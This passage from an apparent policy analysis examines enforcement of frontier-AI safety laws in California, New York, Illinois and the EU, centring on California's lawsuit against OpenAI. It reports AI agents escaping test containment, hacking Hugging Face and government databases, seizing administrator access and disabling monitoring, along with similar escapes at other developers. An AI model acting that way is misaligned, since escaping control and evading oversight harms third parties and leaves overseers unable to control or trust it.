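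A famous developer could still be fined first if it gave the Commission misleading or incomplete answers. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during its review of the company's purchase of WhatsApp, and it didn't have to prove that the purchase had harmed anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have now answered, or will have to answer, detailed questions about every escape from containment. If either left out an incident that later became public, the Commission would have a simple case against a prominent developer.

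A large safety case will probably be slow. The Commission took about 13 months to fine Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act and almost two years to fine X. At that speed, a case opened against a leading developer in January 2027 would lead to a fine between February and the end of 2028. The Commission could fine a developer that ignored two of its letters much sooner.

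## Who faces the first cases over frontier safety duties?

Laws on the most powerful AI models cover so few companies that the first to be penalised will almost certainly be large and well known. By early December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty under any of these laws. California had sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents, but under much older laws. A watchdog had twice accused OpenAI of breaking the state's new safety law, and California hadn't said whether it was investigating.

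### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety plan, called a framework.

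The framework explains how the developer deals with "catastrophic risk". According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this means a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

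Developers must also publish a report before they release a frontier model. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* adds that they must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

California State Assembly analysts called SB 53 a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out the yearly audits, 72-hour reporting deadline and larger penalties in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York has since adopted the 72-hour deadline in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois has adopted both the deadline and the audits.

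| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Jan 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027; safety plans and audits Jan 2028 | Aug 2025; fines from Aug 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Revenue threshold for heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
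| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives at imminent risk.

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models, reduce severe risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can impose much larger fines than the states can.

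### Perhaps ten companies

Nobody has published a list of the companies these laws cover. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly qualify too. Amazon, Microsoft and large Chinese groups such as Alibaba may qualify, depending on how much computing power they used. That suggests the state laws cover between five and a dozen large developers, and that the EU's lower threshold covers more. New York and Illinois should soon have a firmer count, because both require large developers to file details about themselves.

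Suppose the state laws cover ten large developers, nine of which were well known beforehand. The first target is then certain to be large. The chance that it is also well known is 90% if all ten are equally likely to come first, and close to 100% if the chance depends on the number of people affected. A well-known first target would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the enforcer prefers well-known firms, because the law's scope is enough to explain it, as with the Digital Markets Act.

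There is also no large group of typical violators to compare the target with, but an enforcer can still choose which of the ten to pursue and for what kind of breach. So far, the lawsuit and the watchdog's complaints have all concerned OpenAI.

### Two complaints from the Midas Project

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made its first complaint in February 2026, days after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". At that level, OpenAI's safety plan called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

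OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. The company acknowledged that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. To win such a case, California would probably have to show either that the plan required the safeguards whenever cyber risk was high, or that the model could work independently for long periods.

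The second complaint, in September, is much simpler. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a new plan to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had since made three major releases without publishing any tiers.

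OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older plan, the Preparedness Framework, and rated the newest one's cyber risk as "critical". But the Midas Project says the older plan doesn't cover loss of control.

An official could check most of the September complaint by reading the new plan and three published safety reports. OpenAI might reply that it had assigned the tiers privately, and the dispute would then be about whether it had promised to publish them. At SB 53's maximum penalty, a court could impose $3 million if it counted each release as a violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

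The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Nearly ten months later it had announced no action under SB 53. It may still be investigating, but regulators elsewhere have often penalised this kind of easily proved breach first.

### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents reached five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

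State officials reacted quickly. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI, accusing it of failing to check that its isolated environment really was isolated. Fifteen states backed the demands, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They wanted OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the testing was safe, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

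California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September. He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack.

In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough safeguards and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while breaking its own internal policies.

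According to Bonta, OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases of health information as well as Hugging Face, and gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports.

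Bonta is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay civil penalties. At a press conference, he summarised the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

### Why California used older laws

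The complaint's title cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's law on public nuisance, which means harm to rights that a community shares. The opening pages, which set out the case, do not mention SB 53.

SB 53 could still matter indirectly. A practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law because it breaks another law, and Bonta's claim that OpenAI broke its own policies resembles SB 53's rule that a developer must follow its framework. But Bonta is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, and hasn't named OpenAI OpCo, which would be the obvious defendant in such a case. OpenAI's framework makes OpCo responsible for complying with SB 53, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade blog.

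The July attack is also hard to bring under SB 53. Politico reported that it fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that the July attack met this description, but OpenAI could reasonably disagree.

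The older laws also offer broader remedies. SB 53's enforcement clause allows only civil penalties, but Bonta is asking for orders about how OpenAI tests its models. For a company this large, those orders could matter more than any penalty he is likely to win.

The penalties are hard to compare. Under the Unfair Competition Law, each defendant would pay up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties could total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single serious violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022, an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, under this law and a similar one on false advertising.

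The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. That paint was already in people's houses. The known harm from OpenAI's tests is much smaller, so Bonta will have to rely more on the risk of future attacks.

### Was OpenAI singled out?

Pusateri complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

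Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The weakness behind these incidents also seems common. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. All four companies are based in California, so Bonta could presumably have investigated any of them.

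OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, while Anthropic's own assessment in September covered four break-ins to outside systems. These figures aren't directly comparable, because agents can escape control without breaking into another organisation. Even so, an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted for days without the developer noticing was a natural first case for an enforcer.

It is less clear that OpenAI was more careless than Anthropic. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to attack Hugging Face, whereas a misconfiguration had connected Anthropic's models to the internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation. OpenAI could argue that Anthropic made the more basic mistake.

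Bonta's office had also dealt with OpenAI before. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta announced that he had secured concessions to ensure that the company would prioritise safety when it changed its corporate structure. The agreement called for an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), a newsletter summary of Politico's reporting. Because Bonta had personally approved OpenAI's safety promises, he had an extra reason to act when they seemed to fail.

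Public attention may have mattered too. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot, and Florida had sued in June. Bonta publicised his case, including in his weekly newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). But he filed it 13 days after the November election, so there is less reason to suspect an electoral motive than with Sephora.

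The scale of the attack and the dispute over the subpoenas are probably enough to explain why OpenAI came first. Refusing to cooperate also made things worse for Cignet and 4chan. But the public has heard much more about how OpenAI answered Bonta's questions than about whether he asked other companies the same ones. Shopifreaks reports that he is watching the wider industry. If he never acts against another developer with a similar record, OpenAI's objection will look stronger.

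### Does the AI Act cover internal testing?

The European Commission would face a problem similar to the one Bonta avoided. Euronews reported in October that the break-ins had raised questions about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

Article 2 of the act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the act does not cover an experimental model in its own laboratory, however much damage the model does.

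That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The attack on a real company clearly took place outside the laboratory, but the act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape doesn't fit that definition well.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, not only from its sale or use. If nothing before market launch counted, the reference to development would have little purpose. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. A developer could reply that Article 55 can't override an explicit exemption, and that its duties apply only once a model is on the market.

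Some of the agents in July may have used a model that was already available. The states' letter to OpenAI links to a press report that names GPT-5.6 Sol as well as unreleased models, and OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. The exemption would be harder to apply to that model.

The timing may cause another dispute. The safety duties have applied since August 2025, but the attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The AI Office has been able to question OpenAI and Anthropic without settling these disputes, but fining them over the escapes would be harder.

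### Would quiet breaches go unpunished?

A missing risk tier harms nobody directly, and outsiders noticed this one only because the Midas Project compared OpenAI's documents. If enforcers wait for incidents, developers could neglect their safety plans for years without consequences. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But publishing a plan achieves little if nobody makes the developer follow it.

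One year of SB 53 is too short to show that California will ignore breaches that attract little attention. An attorney general with limited staff has good reason to deal first with an attack on another company. But a small case over the missing tiers would take few resources, and a win would show every covered developer that its published plan is binding. There are only about ten such developers, so all of them would hear about it, much as neighbouring paper mills heard about each other's fines.

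Enforcement that follows incidents can also discourage companies from disclosing them. Boone reports that Bonta uses OpenAI's own admissions against it, citing its statement that agents had disabled monitoring and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may respond by publishing less.

The lawsuit doesn't only punish openness, though, since Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing 27 incidents instead of more than 80. OpenAI couldn't have hidden the Hugging Face attack, because the victim discovered it first. Companies are more tempted to stay silent when their agents escape without anyone outside noticing.

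Suppose a lawsuit over an incident would cost a developer $10 million. If disclosing the incident leads to a lawsuit half the time, the expected cost of disclosure is $5 million. If outsiders discover only 10% of hidden incidents but always sue when they do, the expected cost of hiding it is $1 million. Removing the incentive to hide incidents would take an extra penalty of at least $40 million, far more than SB 53's $1 million. But if audits uncovered half of hidden incidents, almost any extra penalty would be enough.

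Another approach is to penalise companies less when they report their own breaches. The German authority did this when it fined Knuddels only €20,000. American aviation has a more formal scheme, in which pilots who confidentially report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. On similar terms, AI developers could safely report escapes that harmed nobody, while an attack like the one on Hugging Face could still lead to a lawsuit.

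Employees may also reveal what a company hides. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels and protections for employees who raise safety concerns. From January 2027, large developers in Illinois must let staff report anonymously and give them monthly updates on any investigation.

The Illinois audits, which start in 2028, should be better at finding breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. Auditors will have access to unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law. They should easily spot a missing risk tier, but will find it harder to judge whether a developer's tests and safeguards are good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a policy proposal from OpenAI, warns that the necessary testing methods and certified assessors don't yet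 exist.

Auditors also have to check compliance with the law as written, and Illinois defines reportable incidents narrowly. If an escape during testing hurts nobody, a developer may not have to report it, so an auditor may have no reason to look for it.

In August, OpenAI proposed a partial solution, asking California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to Constantin, the proposal's definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not the one in which agents took over parts of OpenAI's own systems.
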